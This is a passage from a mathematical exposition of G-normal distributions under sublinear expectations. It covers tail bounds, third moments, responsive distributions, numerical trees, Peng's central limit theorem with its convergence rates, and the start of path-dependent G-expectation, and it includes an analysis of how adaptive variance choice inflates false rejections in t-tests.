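The first row is perhaps the most surprising, since every move is fair and yet the position can end above zero two times out of three. The strategy uses high volatility while the position is below zero, which gives it more chances to cross, and low volatility once it is above. The final position has density $\tfrac43\phi(x)$ above zero and $\tfrac13\phi(x/2)$ below, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Positive outcomes average 0.80 and negative ones average $-1.60$, so the larger losses exactly offset the more frequent gains and the mean is still zero.

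The largest probability that $|X|>r$ has no closed formula when the lowest volatility is positive. Adding the two one-sided tails overestimates it, because the volatility strategy that maximises one tail does not maximise the other. Peng and Zhou bound the excess by $2(1-\underline\sigma/\overline\sigma)\,\Phi(-2r/\overline\sigma)$ for $r>\overline\sigma/2$. At $r=3.92$, where the widest normal law has 2.5 per cent on each side, the sum is 6.67 per cent and the excess is less than 0.005 of a percentage point. The excess is this small because a path that gets near one of two distant levels has almost no chance of reaching the other.

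If the lowest volatility is 0, the factor in the formula is 2, because the best strategy is to run at full volatility until the path first touches the level $r$ and stop there, and a Brownian path is twice as likely to touch a level at some time as to end beyond it. In this case, Li and Li find that the upper probability of ending exactly at $r$ equals that of ending at or above it. They also obtain the two-sided probability as an infinite series.

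### How a researcher could exploit the tail

Peng and Zhou apply the formula to significance tests. The usual t-test of whether the mean of some measurements is zero compares the sample average with the spread of the sample. If the mean is zero, a test at the 5 per cent level should reject that hypothesis in 5 per cent of studies. Suppose, though, that the researcher can influence the variance of each new observation after seeing the earlier ones. In Peng and Zhou's example, an economist surveying incomes chooses each respondent's age as the survey goes on. Older people's incomes vary more, so by choosing the age, the economist also influences the variance.

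A researcher who wants a significant result does best to take high-variance observations while the running total is below the critical value and low-variance ones while it is above. In a one-sided test with known bounds, this raises the rate of false rejections from $\alpha$ to $2\alpha/(1+\underline\sigma/\overline\sigma)$, which never exceeds $2\alpha$.

The effect also appears in the more realistic case where the researcher doesn't know the volatility bounds and uses the sample's own variance instead. Peng and Zhou simulated a million such studies with a true mean of zero and volatility between 0.8 and 1. The two-sided test rejected in 5.65 per cent of studies with 20 observations and 5.89 per cent with 200, compared with about 5.56 per cent from the formula for known bounds. The simulated rates are probably higher because the t-test divides by the spread of the sample, which is smaller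 than the upper bound the formula assumes.

The increases are modest, but Peng and Zhou argue that they would be hard to detect because each simulated sample looks like an ordinary normal one. *A robust and p-hacking-proof significance test under variance uncertainty* (2025) proposes a test meant to withstand this kind of manipulation.

### The third moment

The third moment calls for the same method. Since $X$ scales with $\sqrt t$, the solution that starts from $\varphi(x)=x^3$ has the form $u(t,x)=t^{3/2}P(x/\sqrt t)$. Substituting this into the G-heat equation for volatilities between 1 and 2 gives

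$$\sigma^2P''(y)+y\,P'(y)-3P(y)=0,\qquad \sigma=2\text{ where }P''>0,\quad\sigma=1\text{ where }P''<0 .$$

We expect $P$ to bend upwards above some point $b$ and downwards below it. Mathematicians call $b$ a free boundary, because its position is part of what we have to find. Let $N$ be a standard normal variable. The general solution on each side is a combination of two known averages, and the requirement that $P(y)$ behave like $y^3$ far from zero leaves one unknown constant on each side:

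$$P(y)=\begin{cases}y^3+12y+\alpha\,E\big[((y+2N)^-)^3\big],&y\ge b,\\[3pt]y^3+3y+\beta\,E\big[((y+N)^+)^3\big],&y\le b.\end{cases}$$

The second derivative must be zero at $b$ from both sides. This fixes the constants in terms of $b$:

$$\alpha=\frac{-b}{E[(b+2N)^-]},\qquad \beta=\frac{-b}{E[(b+N)^+]} .$$

The two pieces must also have the same height at $b$, which leaves one equation for $b$ itself. The slopes then match automatically, since the differential equation reduces to $bP'(b)=3P(b)$ there. The numerical solution is $b\approx-0.782$, which gives $\alpha\approx0.626$. The upper third moment is therefore

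$$\hat{\mathbb E}[X^3]=P(0)=8\alpha\,E\big[(N^-)^3\big]\approx0.626\times6.383\approx3.995 .$$

Mingshang Hu's *Explicit solutions of G-heat equation with a class of initial conditions* carries out this construction for all odd powers and proves that there is only one negative boundary. His equations set the highest volatility to 1. With the lowest at $\tfrac12$, they give a third moment of about 0.4994. Rescaling to a highest volatility of 2 multiplies this by $2^3$, which gives the same 3.995. For the wider range from 0 to 2, they give about 5.1.

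The strategy that gives this number uses volatility 2 while the position is above $-0.78\sqrt s$, where $s$ is the time left, and volatility 1 below it. The cube is convex only above zero, but a path slightly below zero with plenty of time left may still climb to where large swings raise the expected cube. The boundary rises to zero as $s$ shrinks to zero.

Hu proves that every odd moment from the third on has a positive upper expectation, which seems to contradict the symmetry $X\overset d=-X$. In ordinary probability, the symmetry forces the third moment to vanish:

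$$E[X^3]=E[(-X)^3]=-E[X^3].$$

Under a sublinear expectation, $X^3$ and $-X^3$ can have the same nonzero upper expectation, which here is 3.995. The upper expectation of $-X^3$ is minus the *lower* expectation of $X^3$, so the lower expectation of $X^3$ is $-3.995$. The set contains both the law with the long right tail and its mirror image. We get the mirror image by reflecting the strategy, using volatility 2 below $+0.78\sqrt s$ and volatility 1 above.

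### A variable that does reduce to normal laws

The misreading does describe a genuine object, though a different one. Li and Kulperger (2018), in *An Iterative Approximation of the Sublinear Expectation of an Arbitrary Function*, define a semi-G-normal variable as a product $W=ZY$. Here $Z$ has the maximal distribution on $[1,2]$, so we know only that it lies in that interval, $Y$ is standard normal, and $Y$ is independent from $Z$. The order matters: something fixes the volatility before any noise appears. The nested formula for independence then gives

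$$\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(W)]=\max_{1\le\sigma\le2}E\big[\varphi(\sigma Y)\big].$$

The inner average over $Y$ is an ordinary one, and the maximal distribution of $Z$ picks out its highest value.

$W$ and $X$ agree on every convex or concave payoff. They disagree about skewness, and about tails:

| | Semi-G-normal $W$ | G-normal $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Upper expectation of the square | 4 | 4 |
| Upper probability of a value above 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
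| Upper probability of a value above 3.29 | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| Upper third moment | 0 | 3.995 |

Someone who believes that the volatility is constant, or at least that it doesn't react to the quantity itself, should use the left column.

Li and Kulperger introduced the semi-G-normal variable as a computational step. Their method divides the period into $n$ equal parts and models the movement in each as a scaled semi-G-normal variable, independent from the earlier ones. The calculation works backwards, and each step requires only ordinary normal averages and a choice of the best volatility for each position. For the cube, one step gives 0. Two steps give 2.54, which is the 7.18 found earlier for two full-length steps, rescaled to steps of half the period. As $n$ grows, the result tends to the value for $X$, by the central limit theorem for variables with uncertain variance. Li and colleagues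 call the semi-G-normal distribution a hybrid of the normal and the G-normal, because its variance is uncertain but it has no skewness.

### The law behind a single answer

*Responsive Distribution of G-normal Random Variables*, by Ziting Pei, Shige Peng, Xingye Yue and Xiaotao Zheng, calls the law that produces the highest average of a test function the responsive distribution of that function. It is the law of the final position when the volatility follows the switching rule. The responsive distribution is $N(0,4)$ for $x^2$ and $N(0,1)$ for $-x^2$. For the payoff that is 1 above zero and 0 elsewhere, it is the lopsided density given earlier.

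The idea is older than the name. Hu, Peng and Song (2016), in *Stein Type Characterization for G-normal Distributions*, call any law in the set that attains the highest average of $\varphi$ a realization of $\varphi$. They prove that under such a law $\mu$,

$$\int\Big[\tfrac x2\,\varphi'(x)-G\big(\varphi''(x)\big)\Big]\mu(dx)=0$$

for every bounded $\varphi$ with two bounded continuous derivatives. Conversely, a sublinear distribution whose realizations all satisfy the identity is G-normal. When there is only one volatility, the identity reduces to the one that Charles Stein used to recognise normal laws.

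The identity also holds for the cube, even though the cube is unbounded. It becomes $\tfrac32E_\mu[X^3]=9\,E_\mu[X^+]$, so the third moment is six times the average of the positive part. No law in the set gives the positive part an average above 0.80, so the third moment cannot exceed about 4.79. The value 3.995 is within this bound and corresponds to an average positive part of 0.67.

Hu and colleagues allow a test function to have several realizations. For $\varphi(x)=x$, every law in the set is a realization, because all of them have mean zero. Pei and colleagues describe the responsive distribution as unique once the test function is given, but this depends on a convention for choosing the volatility where the second derivative is zero. Their continuous rule takes the highest volatility there, and one version of their discrete rule takes the lowest. For $\varphi(x)=x$, these conventions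 would give $N(0,4)$ and $N(0,1)$ respectively, though the upper expectation is the same for both.

### Two trees

Pei and colleagues compute the responsive distribution with a pair of trinomial trees, in which a position can move to one of three places at each step. With time step $\Delta t$, spacing $h$ and volatility $\sigma$, the position moves up or down by $h$ with probability $\sigma^2\Delta t/(2h^2)$ each, and otherwise stays where it is. The move has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2\Delta t$, as required. The probabilities are valid only if $\overline\sigma^2\Delta t\le h^2$.

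The backward tree starts at the end, where the value at each position is the payoff. One step earlier, the value $U_i$ at position $ih$ comes from the later values $V$ through

$$U_i=V_i+\max_{\sigma}\frac{\sigma^2\Delta t}{2h^2}\,\big(V_{i+1}-2V_i+V_{i-1}\big).$$

The bracket is a discrete version of the second derivative, so the maximum is reached at the highest volatility where the bracket is positive and at the lowest where it is negative. The algorithm stores this choice at every node. The value at the starting node approximates $\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)]$. The forward tree then starts with probability 1 at zero and spreads it step by step, using the stored volatilities. The probabilities at the final step approximate the responsive distribution.

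With two time steps, the example of the cube can be worked by hand. Suppose the volatility lies between 1 and 2, with $\Delta t=\tfrac12$ and $h=\sqrt2$. At volatility 2, the position moves up or down by $h$ with probability 1/2 each. At volatility 1, it moves up or down by $h$ with probability 1/8 each and stays where it is with probability 3/4.

| Position | Payoff at the end | Value halfway | Volatility chosen halfway | Final probability |
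|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.83 | 22.63 | | | 0.2500 |
| 1.41 | 2.83 | 11.31 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | either | 0.3125 |
| −1.41 | −2.83 | −4.95 | 1 | 0.3750 |
| −2.83 | −22.63 | | | 0.0625 |

At the start the second difference is $11.31-4.95$, which is positive, so the first step uses volatility 2 and the value is $(11.31-4.95)/2=3.18$. Weighting the payoffs by the final probabilities also gives 3.18. With four time steps and $h=1$, the value rises to 3.73, compared with the exact value of 3.995.

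Pei and colleagues prove that both trees converge. They apply a standard theorem to the backward tree, because its recursion is an ordinary finite-difference scheme for the G-heat equation in which raising later values never lowers earlier ones. The forward tree is harder because its probabilities depend on the sign of the second derivative, and a sequence of functions can converge while its second derivatives do not. They therefore study the product of the second derivative and the variance it determines. This product satisfies its own equation, and they show that its discrete version converges.

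That argument assumes that a comparison principle holds for the new equation and that the equation describing how the probabilities evolve over time has a unique solution. I find both assumptions plausible when the lowest volatility is positive, but the theorem depends on them.

### The test on sin(3x)

The main numerical test uses $\varphi(x)=\sin(3x)$ with variance between 0.04 and 1, so the volatility lies between 0.2 and 1. The function alternates between convex and concave, and its average under every normal law with mean zero is 0 because it is odd. As with Song's periodic function, the path moves slowly near the humps and quickly through the troughs.

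This leaves a visible mark on the density. If $p$ is the density of the position, the equation that carries it forward is

$$\partial_tp=\tfrac12\,\partial_{xx}\big((\sigma^*)^2p\big).$$

The product $(\sigma^*)^2p$ cannot jump, so wherever the volatility switches, $p$ must jump by the ratio of the two variances. This ratio is 25 in this test and 4 in the running example, where the density for the event $X>0$ rises fourfold at zero.

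Pei and colleagues measured how far the computed density was from one computed with 3,200 time steps, using the square root of the integrated squared difference. They also measured the largest error in the second derivative halfway through the period:

| Time steps | Spacing $h$ | Distance between densities | Largest error in the second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.0595 | 0.702 |
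| 200 | 0.078 | 0.0345 | 0.652 |
| 400 | 0.055 | 0.0174 | 0.305 |
| 800 | 0.039 | 0.0086 | 0.193 |

From 200 steps on, doubling the number of steps halves the distance between the densities. This is second-order convergence in the spacing $h$, since halving $h$ takes four times as many time steps. The second derivative converges more slowly and less regularly. This has a limited effect because the forward tree uses only the derivative's sign, which is most likely to be wrong close to a switching point.

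The table compares the trees with a reference density computed by the same method, so it shows that they converge but not whether the limit is correct. Hu's equations give the third moment exactly, so testing the cube would have provided an independent check. The tests also use $\overline\sigma^2\Delta t/h^2\approx0.83$. The probabilities are still valid at that value and the method appears to work, but the proof for the second derivative requires at most ½.

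### Sampling for a question

Pei and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to sample from a G-normal variable before deciding what to estimate, and that one should "only sample for purpose and never sample for the sake of sampling". In ordinary statistics we can draw a large sample first and decide later what to estimate from it, but a G-normal variable gives us no particular law to draw from until we choose a test function. Normal draws with various volatilities leave out the reactive laws, as the block simulations did.

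In the running example, suppose we draw a large sample from the responsive distribution for the event $X>0$. Two thirds of the values are positive, which matches the upper probability of that event. But the average cube is about $-3.19$, because the losses are rarer but larger than the gains, so using the sample to estimate the upper third moment would give the wrong sign. The average square is 2, which is half the reserve that $X^2$ requires.

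Sampling from individual laws in the set is still useful. A payoff's average under any of these laws cannot exceed its upper expectation, so a sample generated with any adapted volatility that stays within the range gives a lower bound on the upper expectation, up to sampling error, and the same sample works for every payoff. Someone studying how a statistical procedure behaves under uncertain volatility has good reason to generate data from many laws in the set, as long as the volatility in some of them depends on the past.

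Sampling from the responsive distribution of $\varphi$ also does not help us compute $\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)]$, because we must first run the backward tree, which already gives that value. We can use the sample to see what the worst case looks like, for example how often the loss behind a reserve is moderate and how often it is extreme.

Choosing a test function does not affect the share price. It only selects, from the laws we have not ruled out, the one that would cost us most, and a different contract on the same price would select another. Pei and colleagues compare the situation to quantum mechanics, where a state is indefinite until someone measures it. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a quantum state fixes the probabilities for every possible measurement in advance, and the measurement then produces a real outcome.

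## The central limit theorem with uncertain variance

By the classical central limit theorem, sums of many small independent quantities with finite variance are approximately normal, whatever the distribution of each quantity. Peng's *A New Central Limit Theorem under Sublinear Expectations* (2008) proves a counterpart in which the limit is G-normal. It also contains a law of large numbers, which is easier to prove and already shows how limits behave when the distribution is uncertain.

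### Averages that settle in an interval

Let $Y_1,Y_2,\dots$ be identically distributed, each independent from all its predecessors taken together, with a mean known only to lie between $\underline\mu$ and $\overline\mu$. For every continuous test function $\varphi$ that grows no faster than linearly,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\varphi\Big(\frac{Y_1+\dots+Y_n}{n}\Big)\Big]=\max_{\underline\mu\le v\le\overline\mu}\varphi(v).$$

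The right-hand side is the upper expectation of $\varphi(\eta)$, where $\eta$ has the maximal distribution on the interval $[\underline\mu,\overline\mu]$.

The squares of independent copies of $X$ have means between 1 and 4, and their average can end up anywhere in that interval. If each day's volatility were instead the lowest or highest value with equal chances, the average would converge to 2.5. When only the range is known, someone who must pay the distance between the average and 2.5 needs a reserve of 1.5 in the limit, and someone who will receive that distance is guaranteed nothing.

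A short argument explains the result when the $Y_i$ have finite variance. Under any law in the set, let $m_i$ be the mean of $Y_i$ given the past. Each $m_i$ lies in the interval, so their average does too. The differences $Y_i-m_i$ have mean zero given the past, so they are uncorrelated and the standard deviation of their average shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For the squares of $X$, the fourth moment of $X$ is at most 48, so the average of 10,000 differences has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{48/10{,}000}\approx0.07$. The average square is therefore unlikely to be far outside the interval. Any value $v$ in the interval is attainable, because some law gives every $Y_i$ the mean $v$. Peng requires only a bound on $\hat{\mathbb E}[|Y_i|^{1+\delta}]$ for some $\delta>0$, which is weaker than finite variance.

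The average square does not converge under some laws. If the volatility is 1 for the first ten days, 2 until day 100, 1 until day 1,000 and so on, the average square keeps swinging between about 1.3 and 3.7.

In ordinary probability the limit of an average is a constant, and the maximal distribution plays the same part here. Constants satisfy $ac+bc=(a+b)c$. A maximal variable satisfies

$$a\eta+b\eta'\overset d=(a+b)\,\eta\qquad\text{for all }a,b\ge0,$$

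where $\eta'$ is an independent copy, and Peng notes that this relation characterises maximal distributions. The function $u(t,x)=\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(x+t\eta)]$ solves

$$\partial_tu=\overline\mu\,(\partial_xu)^+-\underline\mu\,(\partial_xu)^- ,$$

which contains no second derivative, so nothing diffuses. The position moves at some speed between the two bounds, without noise. If the bounds coincide, $\eta$ is a constant and the theorem reduces to the classical law of large numbers. Constants are also independent of everything in both directions, a property that, among variables with uncertain laws, only maximal ones can share.

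### The statement and its hypotheses

Now let $X_1,X_2,\dots$ be identically distributed and mean-free, again with each independent from all its predecessors together. Suppose that $\hat{\mathbb E}[|X_1|^{2+\delta}]$ is finite for some $\delta>0$, and write

$$S_n=\frac{X_1+\dots+X_n}{\sqrt n}.$$

Then, for the same class of test functions,

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(S_n)]=\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)],$$

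where $X$ is G-normal with the same lowest and highest variance as $X_1$. When those two variances are equal, this is the classical theorem.

The steps do not have to be identically distributed. Peng's proof uses only their means and variances, so a sum may mix coin steps, normal steps and G-normal steps as long as they all have the same variance range. *Multi-dimensional central limit theorems and laws of large numbers under sublinear expectations* (2012) allows the ranges to differ, provided that their average distance from a common range tends to zero as the number of steps grows. A share could thus have a much wider range on every day whose number is a perfect square without changing the limit, because the proportion of such days tends to zero.

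The theorem needs a stronger moment condition than in ordinary probability, where a finite variance is enough. Consider steps that equal $k$ or $-k$ with probability $1/(2k^2)$ each and are otherwise 0, where $k$ may be any whole number. These steps have variance 1 for every $k$, and for any fixed $k$ the sum of $n$ steps, divided by $\sqrt n$, converges to $N(0,1)$. But if $k$ can depend on $n$, we can choose $k \ge 10\sqrt n$. The chance that any step differs from 0 is then at most 1 per cent, so the sum is almost always exactly 0.

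Li and Hu (2025), in *Limit theorems under nonlinear expectations dominated by sublinear expectations*, use a weaker condition that still excludes this case. They require $\hat{\mathbb E}[(X_1^2-N)^+]$ to tend to 0 as $N$ grows, so that very large values contribute little to the variance under all the laws at once. Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Invariance principle for long-memory linear processes under sublinear expectations*, weaken the condition a little further. They require the second moment of the steps, cut off at a level $c$, to stay bounded as $c$ grows, and $x^2$ times the upper probability of $|X_1|\ge x$ to tend to 0 as $x$ grows.

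### Coin steps of size 1 to 2

Steps with coin-flip signs illustrate the convergence. The upper expectation of $S_n^2$ is 4 for every $n$. The other moments below come from working backwards from the last step and choosing the best step size at each position.

| Number of steps | Upper expectation of $\lvert S_n\rvert$ | Upper third moment | Upper fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 16 |
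| 2 | 1.41 | 3.18 | 32 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 3.46 | 37.3 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 3.66 | 40 |
| Limit | 1.60 | 3.995 | 48 |

For the absolute value and the fourth power, the best size is always 2. This gives a fourth moment of $48-32/n$ and an expected absolute value that alternates above and below its limit as $n$ increases. For the cube, the best rule in these short sums is to use size 2 when the running total is zero or more and size 1 when it is negative.

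When the variance is uncertain, the sum of coin steps develops a skew that grows towards a limit of about 4 as $n$ increases, even though no single step is skewed under any law. Sums of normal steps approach the same limit. Under one fixed law with independent steps, by contrast, the third moment of $S_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so any skew in the steps disappears from the sum.

The cube grows faster than linearly, so it needs an additional argument. Peng shows that convergence for bounded test functions extends to those that grow like $|x|^{p-1}$ whenever the $p$-th absolute moments of $S_n$ stay bounded. The fourth moments in the table stay below 48, so this result applies to the cube with $p = 4$.

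### The proof, one step at a time

Take a bounded test function $\varphi$ with slopes of at most $L$, and let $u$ be the solution of the G-heat equation that starts from $\varphi$. Write $S_{n,i}$ for the sum of the first $i$ steps divided by $\sqrt n$, and define

$$a_i=\hat{\mathbb E}\big[u(1-\tfrac in,\,S_{n,i})\big].$$

By stability, $a_i$ is the upper expectation of $\varphi$ for a sum whose first $i$ steps are the given ones and whose remaining $n-i$ steps are G-normal. So $a_0=\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)]$ and $a_n=\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(S_n)]$. We want to show that replacing all the G-normal steps, one at a time, changes the upper expectation only slightly in total.

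Consider the $i$-th replacement. Let $t=1-i/n$ be the time left after this step, and hold the sum of the earlier steps at $x$. With the given step, Taylor's formula yields

$$\hat{\mathbb E}\big[u(t,x+X_i/\sqrt n)\big]=u(t,x)+\frac1n\,G\big(\partial_{xx}u(t,x)\big)+\text{error},$$

because the first-order term is mean-free and the second-order term is $X_i^2/n$ times half the second derivative. With a G-normal step, the result is exactly $u(t+\tfrac1n,x)$, and the G-heat equation expands this as

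$$u(t+\tfrac1n,x)=u(t,x)+\frac1n\,G\big(\partial_{xx}u(t,x)\big)+\text{error}.$$

The main terms are the same and cancel. Nothing about the step has entered them except its two variances.

We could hold $x$ fixed because of Peng independence. Under the nested formula, the $i$-th step can have any variance in the range, regardless of the earlier steps. By monotonicity and subadditivity, the difference between $a_i$ and $a_{i-1}$ is then at most the largest error over all $x$.

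There are $n$ such errors, so each must be much smaller than $1/n$. This requires some control of the second derivative of $u$, and Peng takes it from a deep estimate by Krylov. If the lowest variance is positive, there is an $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 such that the second derivative differs by at most $C|x-y|^\alpha$ between any two points $x$ and $y$, with a similar bound in time. The error at each step is then at most a constant times

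$$n^{-1-\alpha/2}\,\big(1+\hat{\mathbb E}[|X_1|^{2+\alpha}]\big),$$

which is why the theorem needs a little more than second moments. The $n$ errors add up to something of order $n^{-\alpha/2}$, which tends to zero.

The estimate can fail in two cases. The first is near the end of the sum, because $\varphi$ may have corners that have had no time to smooth out in $u$. Peng therefore compares the sums using $u(h,\cdot)$ in place of $\varphi$, for a small time $h$. This changes the answer by at most a constant times $\sqrt h$, and he lets $n$ go to infinity before $h$ goes to zero. The second case is when the lowest variance is zero, because the second derivative may not exist. Following an idea of Song, Peng adds independent normal noise of small volatility $\varepsilon$ to every step. This raises both ends of the variance range by $\varepsilon^2$, so the estimate applies, and it changes both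 sides of the theorem by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$.

### How fast the sums converge

The proof gives an error of order $n^{-\alpha/2}$ but no value for $\alpha$, so it does not show how many steps are enough. For a single probability distribution, the classical rate is $1/\sqrt n$.

Song first approached the problem through Stein's method. In the Stein identity for G-normal variables, the average of $\tfrac x2F'(x)-G(F''(x))$ is zero under a law that gives the test function $F$ its highest average. Song showed that if a step's third absolute moment is at most $m_3$ under every law, the corresponding average for the step differs from zero by at most $2m_3$ times the steepest slope of $F''$. The resulting rate is $n^{-\gamma/2}$, where $\gamma$ is again an unspecified exponent between 0 and 1. According to Krylov's *On Shige Peng's central limit theorem* (2018), this exponent should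 apparently tend to 0 as the lowest volatility does.

Krylov's own rate is $n^{-1/6}$ for test functions with bounded slopes and steps with a finite third absolute moment. His proof does not need the deep estimate, named after him, that Peng's proof uses. He smooths $u$ by averaging it over a window of width $\varepsilon$ in space and $\varepsilon^2$ in time. For each volatility in the range, the expected value of $u$ along a path cannot rise, and the same holds for the smoothed function. Smoothing introduces an error of order $\varepsilon$, and the Taylor errors add up to order $\varepsilon^{-2}n^{-1/2}$. Choosing $\varepsilon=n^{-1/6}$ balances the two and gives the rate. This bounds the discrete sums from above, and smoothing their value function in the same way gives the bound from below. The lowest variance may be zero, and the constant depends only on the highest volatility and the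 third absolute moment.

If every law of the step has third moment zero and a bounded fourth moment, as for coin steps, Krylov's rate improves to $n^{-1/4}$. He conjectures that this exponent is essentially the best possible, and the following example supports the conjecture. At each step, someone chooses between a fair toss of $\pm1$ and a variable that takes each of the values $\pm n^{1/4}$ with probability $1/(2n)$ and is otherwise 0. Both have third moment 0 and fourth moment 1. Suppose the goal is to maximise the average of $-|S_n|$, which favours small movements. Always choosing the second variable keeps the average of $|S_n|$ near $0.67\,n^{-1/4}$. The matching G-normal variable has a lowest volatility of $n^{-1/4}$, so its average absolute value is at least $0.80\,n^{-1/4}$. The gap is therefore of order $n^{-1/4}$, the same order as Krylov's bound.

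A positive lowest variance permits a better rate. It rests on the bound that Song proved in 2026 for the slope of the second derivative of $u$, a constant times $L/t$. Each replacement with time $t$ left then costs an error proportional to $n^{-3/2}/t$. Adding these up from $t=1/n$ to $t=1$ produces a logarithm. The last step, where the estimate is useless, costs at most $2\overline\sigma L/\sqrt n$ on its own. The result is

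$$\big|\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(S_n)]-\hat{\mathbb E}[\varphi(X)]\big|\le\frac{L}{\sqrt n}\left(\frac{8\,\overline\sigma^2}{\pi\,\underline\sigma^4}\,m_3\log n+2\,\overline\sigma\right).$$

| Result | Lowest variance | Error | Extra steps needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song, Stein's method | positive | $n^{-\gamma/2}$, $\gamma$ unspecified | unknown |
| Krylov | may be zero | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times as many |
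| Krylov, third moments zero | may be zero | $n^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| Song, 2026 | positive | $(1+\log n)/\sqrt n$ | somewhat more than 4 times as many |

Song's constant is explicit, so we can compute the bound for the coin steps, where the variances are 1 and 4 and $m_3=8$. For a payoff with slopes of at most 1, the bound is about 7.5 at $n=10{,}000$ and 1.1 at a million. Even without the theorem, the difference between the two upper expectations is at most 4, because each is within 2 of $\varphi(0)$. The bound improves on this only after about 50,000 steps and falls below 0.1 only after about 250 million. It establishes a rate of convergence but is still too loose to use as an error bar.

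The true errors are much smaller, at least for simple payoffs. After 100 coin steps the upper expectation of $|S_n|$ is 1.592, compared with 1.596 in the limit. Song leaves open whether the logarithm is necessary. His bound also does not cover payoffs that jump, so it gives no rate for the upper probability that a sum exceeds some level.

### A theorem about controlled sums?

A sceptic could object that none of this needs a new theory of expectations. Krylov's paper makes the case by example, since he states and proves the theorem in the language of ordinary probability. He starts with a set $\Theta$ of random variables with mean zero and defines $v_n(1,x)=\varphi(x)$ and

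$$v_n\big(\tfrac kn,x\big)=\sup_{\xi\in\Theta}E\Big[v_n\big(\tfrac{k+1}n,\;x+\tfrac{\xi}{\sqrt n}\big)\Big].$$

The function $v_n$ gives the value to someone who chooses the distribution of each step after seeing the sum so far. The theorem is that $v_n(0,0)$ converges to the highest expected value of $\varphi\big(\int_0^1\sigma_s\,dW_s\big)$ over adapted volatilities, which is the control representation of $X$. Krylov remarks that his setting is equivalent to Peng's for one variable with mean zero.

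The objection is right about the content of the theorem, which anyone who distrusts sublinear expectations can read as a fact about ordinary averages and sequential choices. Krylov's formulation also led to the first convergence rate that holds even when the lowest variance is zero. In his formulation, the worst case results from the choices of a specified person or process, so it is easier to judge whether those choices are plausible.

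Peng's formulation explains why this limit appears. Suppose that the sums $S_n$ converge to some sublinear distribution. A sum of $2n$ steps consists of two blocks of $n$ steps, the second independent from the first, so the limit must have the same distribution as the sum of two independent copies of itself, divided by $\sqrt2$. Blocks of other proportions give the full stability property, which determines the G-normal distribution up to its two variances. The control formulation obtains the stochastic integral by calculation, which does not suggest that every such limit must have the same form.

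Peng's formulation also extends to rules that are not the highest average over a set of laws. One example is a convex expectation, which gives each law $P$ a penalty $c(P)\ge0$ for being implausible and takes the highest value of $E_P[U]-c(P)$. Such rules need not satisfy positive homogeneity. Li and Hu prove a limit theorem for nonlinear expectations that a sublinear one dominates. For a fixed sequence of steps, the function that replaces $G$ in the limiting equation is

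$$\tilde G(a)=\lim_{n\to\infty}n\,\tilde{\mathbb E}\Big[\frac{aX_1^2}{2n}\Big],$$

where $\tilde{\mathbb E}$ is the nonlinear expectation. It turns out to be positively homogeneous again. For a convex expectation the reason is easy to see. Multiplying by $n$ multiplies the penalties by $n$ as well, while the average of $aX_1^2/2$ stays the same, so only laws with no penalty survive. If volatility 1.5 carries no penalty and every other volatility carries some, the sum is in the limit an ordinary normal variable with volatility 1.5. Dropping homogeneity for the individual steps therefore doesn't remove it from the limit. Li and Hu avoid this by letting the distribution of the steps change with $n$.

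### The G-normal as a default

The classical theorem is the usual justification for assuming a normal distribution without checking. Peng's theorem offers a similar justification for the G-normal distribution, since the shape of the individual steps again doesn't affect the limit, which depends only on their variance range. The theorem weakens the strong assumption of independent and identical trials, although Peng presents it as doing without that assumption. The variance range must still be the same at every step, or nearly so on average, and past steps must not narrow it.

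The theorem also supports the G-normal distribution only where the volatility can react to the past. If the volatilities are all set before the first step, the classical theorem for independent steps with different variances applies to each possible schedule, and $S_n$ is approximately normal with the average variance, which lies between 1 and 4. The upper expectations then converge to the highest expectation over normal laws with variances in this range, so the upper third moment tends to 0. The semi-G-normal variable would be the right default for such sums.

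The requirement that the steps are mean-free is more delicate than it looks. If the mean of each step is known only to lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the mean of $S_n$ at $n=10{,}000$ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, which is half the highest volatility in either direction. The uncertainty grows with $\sqrt n$, so no limit exists. Peng's 2008 theorem covers the case in which the uncertain part of the mean shrinks like $1/n$. It concerns the sum

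$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{X_i}{\sqrt n}+\frac{Y_i}{n}\Big),$$

whose limit is $X+\eta$, a G-normal variable plus a maximal one. This suits a share whose total drift over a year is known to within some bounds, however finely one divides the year. It doesn't help someone who adds more and more years.

The two defaults also differ in what they predict. Under one law, the classical theorem predicts a bell-shaped histogram when someone repeats the whole experiment many times, and data can contradict that prediction. Peng's theorem gives only upper and lower bounds on the average of each payoff, so it does not predict a particular histogram. A bell curve, a skewed curve and many others are all compatible with the same G-normal limit.

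Sums with long memory need a different scaling. Gu and Zhang consider steps that are weighted sums of independent shocks, with weights that fall off like $j^{-\beta}$ for shocks $j$ steps away, where $\beta$ lies between ½ and 1. The spread of these sums grows like $n^H$ with $H=\tfrac32-\beta$. For $\beta=0.7$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is about 1,600, compared with 100 for independent steps. After division by $n^H$, the sums converge to a limit that Gu and Zhang write as a highest average over integrals $\int f(x)\,\theta_x\,dW_x$, where $f$ is a fixed function and the volatility $\theta$ stays within its range. Because $f$ is fixed, it changes only how fast variance builds up, so the limit at any single time is still a multiple of a G-normal variable, but its movements over successive periods are no longer independent.

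## G-expectation for processes over time

The central limit theorem describes a sum at a single time, but many payoffs depend on the whole path. Examples include Asian options, which pay according to the average price over a period, and barrier options. Evaluating them requires a sublinear expectation on paths, which Peng builds from the G-normal distribution by working backwards in time.

### Working backwards along a path

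Let $\Omega$ be the set of continuous paths that start at 0, and let $B_t$ be the position of the path at time $t$. Start with payoffs that depend on the path at only finitely many times $0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_n$, written as a test function $\varphi$ of the movements between those times. Treat the movements as G-normal, each independent from all the earlier ones. Then hold all but the last movement fixed, take the upper expectation over the last, and repeat with the function that remains:

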